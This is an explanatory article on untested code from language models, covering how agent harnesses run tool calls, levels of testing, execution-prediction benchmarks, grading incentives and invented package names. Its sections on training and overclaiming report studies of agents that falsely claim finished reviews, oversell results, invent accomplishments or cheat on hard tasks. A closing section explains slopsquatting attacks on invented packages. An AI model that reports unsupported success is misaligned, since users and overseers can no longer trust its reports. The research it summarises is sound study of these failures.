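# Untested code and commands from language models

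## Untested proposals and the ways of testing them

Language models write computer code, shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and configuration files as text, and writing the text does not run it. An untested proposal is code, a command or a configuration that a model offers before any check has been run on it. Some are correct and some fail on first use, and the two can look alike.

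Take a small case. The manager of a British firm asks a chat model for a script that lists overdue invoices. The model replies with a Python script, a command that installs a library the script needs (`pip install python-dateutil`), and a settings file with the name of the invoice spreadsheet and of the column that holds the due dates. Nobody has run the script or the install command. The model has not seen the spreadsheet either, so the column name is a guess. At the core of the script is one short function, which takes two dates as text and returns the number of days between them, or zero if the invoice is not yet due:

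```python
from dateutil.parser import parse

def days_overdue(due, today):
    late = parse(today) - parse(due)
    return max(0, late.days)
```

Three things about this function are easy to confuse: whether it has been tested, whether other code relies on it, and what the model says about it. It is untested because no machine has executed it, but it may be correct. Suppose the manager then asks for a program that emails every late payer. If the model writes the program to call `days_overdue`, the program assumes that the function works, and any error in the function now reaches customers. If the model tells the manager that "The script correctly lists all overdue invoices", that is a claim about the work and needs its own check.

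Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a model can build on a function while stating that nobody has run it, or claim a successful test for a function that no other code uses.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for assessing an agent's statements about its work. A report is everything an agent tells the user, at one stage of a conversation, about what it has done, and a claim is any statement in the report that someone could check. A claim is unsupported if the records of the work contradict it or do not establish it. Suppose the model tried the function on one pair of dates and then wrote that it handles every date format. The records do not show that this is false, but one test is not enough to establish it. The paper counts such a claim as unfaithful, while noting that a lack of support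 does not prove a claim wrong. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, uses a narrower rule and counts a report as unsupported only when the records contradict it.

Under either rule, work can fail without the agent's report being false. "My three tests pass" is accurate if those three tests passed, even if the code would fail a fourth test that the agent never saw. The accuracy of a report is separate from whether the work is finished, so an agent can also misdescribe work it has completed.

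### From the model's text to a result it can read

A chat model without tools takes in text and returns text. If the invoice script crashes on the manager's laptop, the model receives the error message only if the manager pastes it into the conversation.

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools to read and edit files and, where its operators allow it, to run commands. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle for fixing a bug as inspecting the code, proposing a change, running the tests, and revising. An agent that can only read and edit files may save a new version of `days_overdue` to disk, but that version is as untested as one in a chat window.

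Even with full permissions, the model does not execute anything itself. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." *From model to agent*, by Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) at OpenAI, likewise explains that a model only proposes a tool call. The harness, the software around the model, runs the call and returns the result.

This example call follows the format in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide to running shell commands. The harness sends the model the manager's request and a notice that a shell tool is available. The model's reply may begin with an ordinary sentence such as "I'll run the script now." It then gives a structured block containing the tool's name, the command `python overdue.py` and an identifying code, and ends with a marker that a tool call is waiting. The harness runs the command in a shell on the machine and puts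 whatever the program prints into a result block with the same identifying code. It then sends the whole conversation, including the model's reply and the result block, back to the model, which generates its next reply from it.

The ordinary sentence in that reply does not trigger any action. If the model writes "I'll run the script now" but leaves out the structured block, the harness has nothing to execute and the script does not run.

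The model receives execution feedback, such as output, error messages and test results. It may respond with another command or a correction to the file, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each turn in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ends with a message that returns control to the user, such as a report that the agent has added a file. The main product is usually the changed code on the user's machine, and nothing in the basic loop compares the message with that code before the loop stops.

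### What the feedback contains

Programs print ordinary output and error messages through two separate channels, which harnesses often merge. When a program ends, it also returns an exit status, a number that by convention is zero for success and nonzero for failure. The harness determines whether the model receives that number.

The same command can give a model different feedback depending on how the harness reports results. For example, `test -f invoices.csv` checks whether a file exists, but it prints nothing and reports the result only through its exit status. The minimal harness in Anthropic's guide returns a command's text output without the exit status, so the model would receive the same empty result whether or not the file existed. A sample harness from OpenAI adds a line with the exit code whenever a command fails. Microsoft's documentation for the Azure version of OpenAI's interface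 has separate fields for output, errors and exit code.

An exit status of zero can mislead too. If a script catches its own error, prints "could not read file" and ends normally, it exits with zero. In the bash shell, a pipeline of commands takes its status from the last one by default. If a model runs a test suite and pipes the output through `tail` to keep only the final lines, it gets the status of `tail`, which can be zero even when tests fail.

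Long output is another problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Xu and colleagues describe a limit on each command's output that keeps the beginning and end and marks the cut between them. A helper function in Anthropic's guide keeps the first hundred lines and notes the total number. Keeping only the first lines can cut off test results, since pytest, a widely used program for running Python tests, prints its summary of failures at the bottom. Harnesses also stop commands that take too long. OpenAI's sample stops them after ten seconds at most, so a test suite that needs a minute would come back as "timed out", which doesn't show whether the tests pass.

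An agent's trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results on one task. A reader can use it to check whether `python overdue.py` ever ran, and on which version of the file. The version matters because an edit made after the last run leaves the code untested again. A trajectory may not show the state of the world at the end of the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

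### Six checks on one function

Tests differ a great deal in how much they establish. For `days_overdue` they form a rough ladder.

The most basic check is whether the code parses, meaning that its syntax is valid Python. Parsing catches a missing bracket, but it does not run the code, so it misses a misspelled variable name or a call to a function that does not exist. Similarly, a parser will accept any well-formed entry in the settings file, including one that names a column the spreadsheet lacks.

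Next, Python imports the file, which executes the top-level lines, including the one that fetches `parse` from the date library, but still not the body of the function. If the machine lacks the library, the import fails. This step can also reveal an invented package, which is one that a model names in an import or install command but that does not exist in the registry, the public catalogue from which installers download. The names need checking even when the package is real, since the registry lists this one as `python-dateutil` while the import line uses `dateutil`. A successful import on a machine that already had the library does not show that the install command works on another machine.

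Then somebody calls the function with real values and it runs. The manager's spreadsheet contains an invoice due on 03/04/2026, and today is 20/04/2026. The function returns 47 with no error message and an exit status of zero, but the right answer is 17. The library reads the first number of a date as the month whenever it can, so it reads 03/04 as 4 March. Since 20 can't be a month, it reads 20/04 as 20 April, without a warning. A run shows that the code finishes on one input, but not that the result is correct. On another input, such as a blank due date, the same function stops with an error.

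A unit test checks a small piece of code by calling it with fixed inputs and comparing the answer with an expected one. Self-written tests, which a model writes for its own code, catch slips such as a subtraction the wrong way round. They are much weaker against a misunderstanding, because the model usually brings the same misunderstanding to the code and the test. For example, a model might write a function that reads dates month first, and a test that expects an invoice due on 03/04/2026 to be ten days late on 03/14/2026. If the invoices put the day first, the function is wrong but still passes, because the test also puts the month first. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) points out that agents' tests can share the errors of the code they are meant to check.

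An independent test comes from someone other than the model that wrote the code. If the firm's bookkeeper supplies the pair of dates from the spreadsheet and the expected answer, 17, the function fails at once. Researchers do something similar with hidden tests, which the agent never sees and which they run afterwards to judge its work. Cuadron and Gupta take theirs from the histories of real software projects and set two conditions. The new tests must fail on the code before the human developers' change and pass after it, which shows that they detect the behaviour the change introduced. The project's older tests must keep passing, so that an agent cannot get credit for adding one feature while breaking another.

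An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its final code passes the hidden tests. A silent miss occurs when an agent submits a request as finished although the hidden tests for it fail, and the agent gets no sign of the failure.

Hidden tests need their own safeguards. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a procedure that waits until the agent's process has exited, restores any affected test files the agent changed, and then adds the hidden tests. The procedure also scores a run that finds no tests as a failure, since the testing software might otherwise report success. When an agent checks its own work, a report of "no failures" is likewise weak evidence unless the agent also checks how many tests ran.

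The last check is whether the code does what the user wanted. Suppose the model corrects the date order, and the function now returns 17 and passes the bookkeeper's test. If the firm's contracts count lateness in working days, 17 is still wrong, and no test that counts calendar days will reveal it. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) gives this as a reason for caution about pass-or-fail scores, because a change can pass permissive tests and still miss the developer's intent. Tests can also be too strict. Anthropic mentions tasks that require a script but don't specify a file path, while the tests check only one path, so a good script saved elsewhere fails. The ladder is therefore only rough, because code can satisfy the user and still fail an independent test.

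Shell commands don't fit the ladder well. If the manager asks for a command that deletes last year's invoice files, bash can check its syntax without executing it, and a careful user can first list the files it would match. The next step would be to run the command, but running it on the real folder deletes the files even if they are the wrong ones. A trial on a copy of the folder avoids the damage, provided the copy resembles the original in the ways that matter.

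## Why a model proposes code it has not run

A chat model without tools cannot test its scripts, but that does not explain why it gives a definite answer when it lacks the facts, or why its message can read as if somebody had tried the code. Researchers offer four explanations. The model may lack facts about the machine, or it may mispredict what its code will do. Scoring may favour guessing over admitting ignorance, and training may have rewarded work for looking finished. All four can be true at once, but they imply different effects of giving the model a tool.

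### Facts that the prompt does not contain

The model could not have worked out the column name in the invoice example by reasoning better, because the name was in a file it had never seen. The same is true of the installed version of a library, the permissions on a folder and the current contents of a package registry.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that takes 102 software repair tasks an agent can solve and changes the machine while keeping the task. In one version, the agent cannot write to the source folder because the administrator account owns it. In another, the project needs a package that is missing and that the agent cannot download. In a third, the reported bug is already gone. A model that sees only the bug report cannot tell which of these machines it has, so it cannot know whether a patch is the right reply.

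An agent can find out whether an action works by trying it. In one run, an agent had its edit refused, looked up who owned the file, and then failed to change the permissions. By the fifth step, it had enough evidence to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could help. Across the benchmark, agents needed an average of about 7.5 steps to collect such evidence.

Other facts appear in a model's training data, but only rarely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one with only its initial training on text) to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The argument builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates how much the sample has missed.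 It also assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, which the usual training objective encourages.

The exact name of a rarely used option in an obscure library resembles a birthday in this respect, though applying the result to code is an inference. The comparison fits a column name in a private spreadsheet less well, because Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on context beyond the prompt and the reply, and the state of a user's machine is that kind of context.

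### Predicting what the code will do

Even with all the relevant facts, a model that cannot run its code has to predict what the code does. Researchers measure this by showing a model a program and an input and asking for the output. In an early test of this kind, *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had a model generate short Python functions, ran them to get the correct outputs, and kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. They filtered out functions that import other code, have side effects or need hard arithmetic, so most of the missing facts described above don't affect the test.

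GPT-4, the best model they tested, got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and 81% with chain of thought, which means writing out its reasoning first. This is one of the functions it got wrong:

```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

The input was `"xxxxaaee"`. The method `rstrip` removes a given letter from the end of a text. The first step removes a's, but this text ends in "e", so nothing changes. The second step removes the two e's and leaves `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, which the function would return if its two steps were reversed.

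Newer models do far better on these short functions. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a model trained partly on execution traces, which record each line a program runs and the values of the local variables around that line. The training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Code World Model predicted 94.3% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly when it reasoned in ordinary language first, 87.7% when it wrote out a predicted trace, and 66.6% when it had to answer at once.

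Longer runs are still difficult to predict. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from Python and C++ programs and turned off all tools. Each case pairs a shorter and a longer run of the same program. In one case, the main loop repeats 5 times in the shorter run and 1,002 times in the longer one. Two further questions ask for the values of certain variables during the longer run, one at a point inside a loop and the other just after the loop ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among completed replies.

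| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
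| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning makes the largest difference, so a model that writes a command with little or no reasoning predicts its result much less accurately than it could. The drop from short to long runs is harder to interpret, because a longer input can also send the program down different branches and produce a longer answer. Chen, Bucur and colleagues caution that their design does not isolate run length as the cause. They also included one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best setting answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the other six settings answered none correctly. One routine cannot represent library code in general, but this result shows that a model can score high on short functions and still fail almost every question about code from a real library.

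A correct prediction can also come from a shortcut. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, collected several programs that solve the same problem in different ways, and gave a model credit only if it predicted every output for all of them. Without chain of thought, GPT-5 scored 84.62% on this test and 18.96% on questions about values partway through the programs. With chain of thought, the second score rose to 64.93%. Those questions target difficult points, such as nested conditions and the ends of loops, which may account for part of the gap. Gao and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right output without following the steps. A model could do that by recognising what kind of function the code is and answering accordingly. This would fail on buggy code, because a bug makes the code do something other than what its general appearance suggests.

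*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that text values made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of Code World Model's wrong predictions. Rahmani then chained simple text functions together, using only functions that the model handled well individually (95.3% accuracy on average). If errors at each step were independent, the model would get a chain of five right about 79% of the time, but it did so only 25% of the time. It made no mistakes on chains of the same length over numbers, lists and other non-text values, although that test had only ten examples for each type.

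Rahmani attributes the difference to tokens, the chunks that a model's software splits text into. The same characters can be split differently depending on the text around them, so a separator that is one token on its own may not appear as that token inside a longer string. This weakness could also affect commands and file paths, which are strings too, though Rahmani tested only Python functions.

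Meta's team found that better execution prediction did not, on its own, help agents fix real software. The team tested smaller versions of its model, with 8 billion parameters. Adding execution traces to the training data raised CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that agents try to fix, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. When the team also added records of agents working in real environments, the resolve rate rose to 22.1%. The agents in these tests could run commands while they worked, so they had less need to predict. The result therefore doesn't show how much a model without tools would benefit from better prediction.

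### Scoring that rewards a guess

A model that is unsure could say so instead of writing code. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer's expected score is then its probability of being correct, while abstaining always scores 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being correct, even one in a hundred.

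They propose a penalty for errors, stated openly in the instructions. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2, but its formula yields 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer has an expected score of 0.6, so the model should give it.

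Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes. In SWE-bench, a patch counts only if it passes the tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and also names SWE-bench.

Training can have the same structure. When Meta trained Code World Model on programming contest problems, a reply earned 1 if its code passed every test within the time and memory limits and −1 otherwise, so a reply with no code would also earn −1. If the code has probability p of passing, the expected reward for submitting it is 2p − 1. This is above −1 for any p above 0, so the best policy is again to submit something every time.

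Applying this argument to untested code is an inference. Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with false statements of fact, where "I don't know" replaces an answer. With code, a model can give an answer and also admit doubt, for example by writing `days_overdue` and adding that nobody has run it. Hidden tests check only the function, so the warning does not affect the score. Right-or-wrong grading can explain why a model writes code instead of declining, but not why it leaves out the warning, and even less why it says the code works.

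The argument is also about the best response to a scoring rule, which a model may not have learned. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a relevant chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good responses. They note that models may lose this match after such training. Such a loss fits their account, but the chart compares two stages of one old model and does not isolate the effect of right-or-wrong scoring.

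### Training that rewards work for looking finished

Hidden tests check only the code a model writes, but human judges usually also read what the model says about it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. The main model then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that reward models inherit a common human preference for fluent, confident answers over hedged ones. If so, a reply that says "The script correctly lists all overdue invoices" can score higher than one that says "I have not run this", even when the scripts are identical.

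In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt writes that in his experience, current AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes his view as being that agents optimise for "apparent success" instead of actual success or honesty.

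They also report that Højmark and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, and that some models then put completing the task ahead of honesty. They add that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported more cheating on its hardest agent tasks and documented agents that invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. The work by Højmark and colleagues bears more directly on the cause because it concerns the effect of training. METR's cases don't establish why the agents behaved as they did.

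The same difficulty affects Smyth and colleagues' own results. They asked agents to review sets of files and checked which files the agents had opened. In 52.8% of the reviews that missed at least one file, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to lie, and each set of files was small enough for the model to take in. The researchers deliberately made no assumption about intent, so their measure can show that a report is false, but not that training for appearances produced it. An agent that had lost track of which files it opened would be scored the same way.

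Greenblatt says that the problems mostly occur on larger or harder tasks, on tasks other than straightforward software engineering, and where a program cannot easily check the work. His account therefore predicts the least trouble in routine coding with good tests. This pattern also supports his explanation, because overselling helps an agent most when the grader has to rely on the agent's own report.

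Another objection is that current AI systems do not "training-game", which means modelling the training process and acting to earn a high reward from it. A reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong makes this claim. If true, it would rule out deliberate strategy, but training could still reinforce confident reports because they score well, and the model could repeat the habit without any awareness of a grader.

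Chen, Zhao and colleagues say that agents keep working on tasks they cannot finish because they were trained to complete tasks, but their experiments do not compare models with different training. One of their results suggests that the options and instructions given to an agent also matter. They gave agents a tool for passing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, which made stopping an acceptable way to end the task. The share of runs that used up the whole step budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, with no retraining. The effect varied between models, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool.

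### How a proposal becomes a premise

A model builds on code it has not checked because it generates each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies. When the manager asks for the program that emails late payers, the model receives the text of `days_overdue` along with the new request. The harness labels the function as part of the model's reply, but the label does not show whether anyone has run it. Output from a run might appear later in the conversation, but if nobody has run the function, the model has to detect that the output is missing.

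The new request is also written as if the function works. The most natural continuation is a program that calls it, since most code that follows a function definition relies on the function working. The model could check whether the dates are in the right order, but nothing in the text prompts it to do so.

Rahmani's work on Code World Model shows how an early error carries forward. In the test, a program repeatedly reorders the values of a few variables, and the model must write out each command and the resulting values. Suppose a, b and c hold 2, 3 and 1, and the next line is `a, b, c = c, a, b`. The right result is 1, 2, 3. If the model writes `a, b, c = b, a, c` instead, it gets 3, 2, 1. Even if it carries out every later command perfectly, it is now working from the wrong values.

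Most failures on long sequences began this way, with a wrong command followed by correct updates. Rahmani then inserted the true command at each step and left the model to predict only the values. The model was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps, whereas its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 when it generated the commands itself. So it could usually work out the consequences of a command, but it treated its own wrong commands as correct.

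This evidence comes from simulated traces of very simple programs, and agents working on real software may behave differently. An agent can reread a file and may notice a contradiction that the model in the simulation had no occasion to look for. The experiment does show that careful reasoning after an error does not help if it starts from the error.

### Where a tool should help

Tools should help most when the cause is missing information. A command that prints the spreadsheet's header row gives the model the column name, and an attempted install shows whether the package is available. But an agent may not act on what it finds. In the benchmark by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, agents collected enough evidence to show that they needed outside help in 98.6% of the runs that required it, but in 33.5% they continued until they ran out of steps.

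Running code should also reduce prediction errors, but only for the inputs the agent tries. If the agent runs `days_overdue` on the manager's invoice, it gets the actual result, 47, and no longer has to predict it. The model still has to recognize that 47 is wrong and predict what the function does with every other date. Running the function can also keep later work from relying on an error, provided the agent tests the function before building on it and reads the result correctly.

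The scoring argument implies that right-or-wrong grading favours testing wherever testing works. If running the code lets an agent fix a bug and raises its chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.8, its expected score rises by the same amount. But when the test environment is broken or the results are unclear, the grading still gives the agent no reason to withhold the code. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about models that can search for information, whose scoring still rewards a guess when the search does not produce a confident answer.

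Tools help least if training has rewarded work for looking finished. An agent that can run its code can still run only one easy test and report complete success, and a grader who reads only the report may not notice. If this explanation is right, access to a shell would improve the code more than it would improve the reliability of the agent's report. Agents that could have checked their work would then still make unsupported claims, especially on tasks where nobody else checks it.

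## Packages that do not exist

Researchers can detect invented packages without running any code. They give a model many programming requests, extract the package names from the import lines and install commands in its replies, and look up each name in the language's registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). The usual measure is the percentage of package mentions that are missing from the registry.

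Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, and their results provided the baseline for later studies. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from the registry descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

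Many of these names were repeatable rather than random. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented names appeared in every run. However, only about a fifth of the names came from more than one of the 16 models.

### Five newer models

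Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models. Each model was given 39,969 prompts once, which produced 199,840 replies in total, with five missing. Churilov checked the package names against the live registries in November, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if all four checks failed to find it. A name still counted as invented if somebody published the package after the model's reply.

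The first three columns of figures give the percentage of package mentions that were invented. The fourth gives the percentage of replies with at least one invented package, and the last gives the percentage of replies in which the model declined or gave no usable code.

| Model | All mentions | Python | JavaScript | Replies affected | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
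| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of nonexistent packages per mention but the lowest per reply, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so a higher setting might give different results. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, does about as well as the others. In 2024, the average rate for open models was about four times the rate for commercial ones. Every model now does worse in Python than in JavaScript, which reverses the 2024 result.

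A model may use an invented package alongside a real one. In one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code to monitor a program and loaded both `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, but only the second exists. A reader who recognised the second name would have little reason to doubt the first.

All five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Of these, 54 are one character away from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that models from different companies may invent the same names because they trained on the same tutorials, which often refer to packages by informal names, or because they extend a naming convention too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look like separate packages but are part of Ember's main package. Four of the 16 npm names are of this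 type. They pose little risk, because the Ember organisation owns the `@ember` prefix and nobody else can publish under it.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates for the same models, between 4.62% and 6.10%. Two mistakes explain most of the difference.

Looking up names in package lists from 2025 made packages published after those lists appear invented, even if they existed when the model named them.

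The other was to treat every name in an import line as the name of a package. The invoice script imports `python-dateutil` as `dateutil`, so a lookup of the import name finds nothing, and a careless count would record a working import as an invented package. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) reports the same problem in a study of 1,134 programs for ordinary tasks. A plain lookup failed to find only `dateutil` and `cv2`, the import name of the image library `opencv-python`. Once the researchers matched these names to their packages, the rate of invented packages was zero.

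Churilov's corrected version accepts a name that appears only in import lines if it belongs to a known package. If the model also writes the name in an install command, the name remains a candidate, because `pip install dateutil` searches the registry for a package with exactly that name.

The corrections removed 296 of the 1,394 invented package names first attributed to Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the names removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 referred to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The list of names shared by all five models shrank from a reported 127 to 104, and 26 of the discarded names came from correct import lines.

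The results support only the conclusion that these models invent packages about as often as the better commercial models of 2024. The corrected rates are all below the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, but the uncorrected rates fell on both sides of that average, and Churilov did not recount the 2024 replies under the new rules. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates.

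*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to overcount invented packages. Modules such as `os` and `math` come with Python, so they are not on PyPI. Treating them as invented raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for this error and found none in the earlier counts. After correcting it, Djire and colleagues still found rates between 16.1% and 47.9% for eight small open models, so DeepSeek's result does not extend to open models in general. However, they asked the models for lists of useful packages, while Churilov asked for help with programming problems.

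The result also depends on how the rate is averaged. The 47.9% figure is the share of all packages named by a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that did not exist. Averaging the rates for each prompt gives a lower figure, 30.0%, because the model's longer lists contained a larger share of invented packages.

The choice of prompts can matter even more. Hillah and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 189 ordinary tasks, which mostly call for well-known libraries, and it invented no packages. When they gave it 100 prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries, 24 of the resulting programs contained an invented package. In Churilov's study, the same model invented a package in 2.75% of its replies. A rate is therefore of little use for judging a model without a description of the prompts.

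### When the install succeeds

These rates leave out cases where a model names the wrong package but somebody has already registered that name, because a lookup finds it and the name counts as real.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, looked for such cases in code from models that people can run on their own computers. They gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and passed a request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B if the smaller model kept naming suspicious packages. Their detector looked up each name on PyPI. If the name existed, a classifier checked the name and its registry record for signs that the package was not a genuine, maintained project. The detector flagged 179 of the 823 names it checked. Of those, 90 were already on PyPI, and Raj and Sahu describe them as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

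That share probably overstates how often the models chose the wrong package. Raj and Sahu did not inspect all the registered packages and acknowledge that some may be legitimate. The most frequently flagged name, `pil`, accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, but `PIL` is the correct import name for the image library Pillow. The import names `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` account for another 18. The detector took names from both import lines and install commands, so some of these flags may be on correct code. About a third of the prompts were also designed to make the models invent packages. The study shows that a lookup does not catch registered names, but it is weak evidence for how often models use the wrong ones.

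The same problem makes a trial installation a poor check. If nobody has registered the name, `pip install` fails with a useful error. Otherwise, pip tries to install whatever the name's owner published, and returns an exit status of zero if that works. Suppose a program needs `tabula-py`, a library for reading tables in PDF files, and the model writes `pip install tabula`. A successful installation shows only that an installable package has the shorter name, and importing it may work too. A test that calls the library's functions could expose an unrelated package, but only after the package is on the machine. Installation can itself run the publisher's code, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, so a malicious package can do its damage during the check.

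Before the work by Spracklen and colleagues, Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly suggested `pip install huggingface-cli`, although no package had that name. Lanyado then published a harmless package under the name, so anyone who ran the command would see it succeed. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports 30,000 downloads in the next three months. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer than 30,000 people may have followed a model's advice.

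Slopsquatting is the malicious version of Lanyado's experiment. An attacker registers a package name that models tend to invent, puts harmful code in the package, and waits for someone to install it. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or to the victim's computer. Names that recur across prompts and models are the best ones to register.

So far, people seem to have registered few of the package names that models invent. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Most of the others have not been inspected, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to reserve the names. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Trying to install an invented package therefore still causes a harmless error in most cases, but the same command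 can install a stranger's code if someone later registers the name.

A coding agent that keeps trying package names until an installation succeeds will discard the unregistered ones and keep any lookalike that somebody has registered. The feedback would lead it from a harmless error to a potentially harmful one. This is an inference from how installation works, since these studies did not measure it. Churilov excludes agents and notes that those able to look up packages might avoid inventing names altogether.

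### What each remedy can catch

A registry lookup is safer than a trial installation because it doesn't download or run the package. Metadata classifiers also examine the package's registry record. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that acts earlier, by preventing the model from writing an unlisted name in an install command. The table shows how these methods would handle four cases.

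| Name in the install command | Trial installation | Registry lookup | Metadata classifier | PackMonitor with a full PyPI list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has registered it | Fails | Flags it | Has no record to examine | Prevents it |
| Wrong package, sparse record | Can succeed | Accepts it | Likely to flag it | Allows it |
| Wrong package, convincing record | Can succeed | Accepts it | Likely to accept it | Allows it |
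| Right package, published very recently | Can succeed | Accepts it | May flag it | Prevents it until the list is updated |

Looking up package names in the registry works best after the model has answered. Djire and colleagues gave models relevant registry entries before they answered, a form of retrieval-augmented generation. This reduced the average rate across eight small models from 29.7% to 18.1%, but the rate for JavaScript rose in seven of the eight. A model can ignore or misuse the entries in its prompt, while checking the finished answer detects every name missing from the registry.

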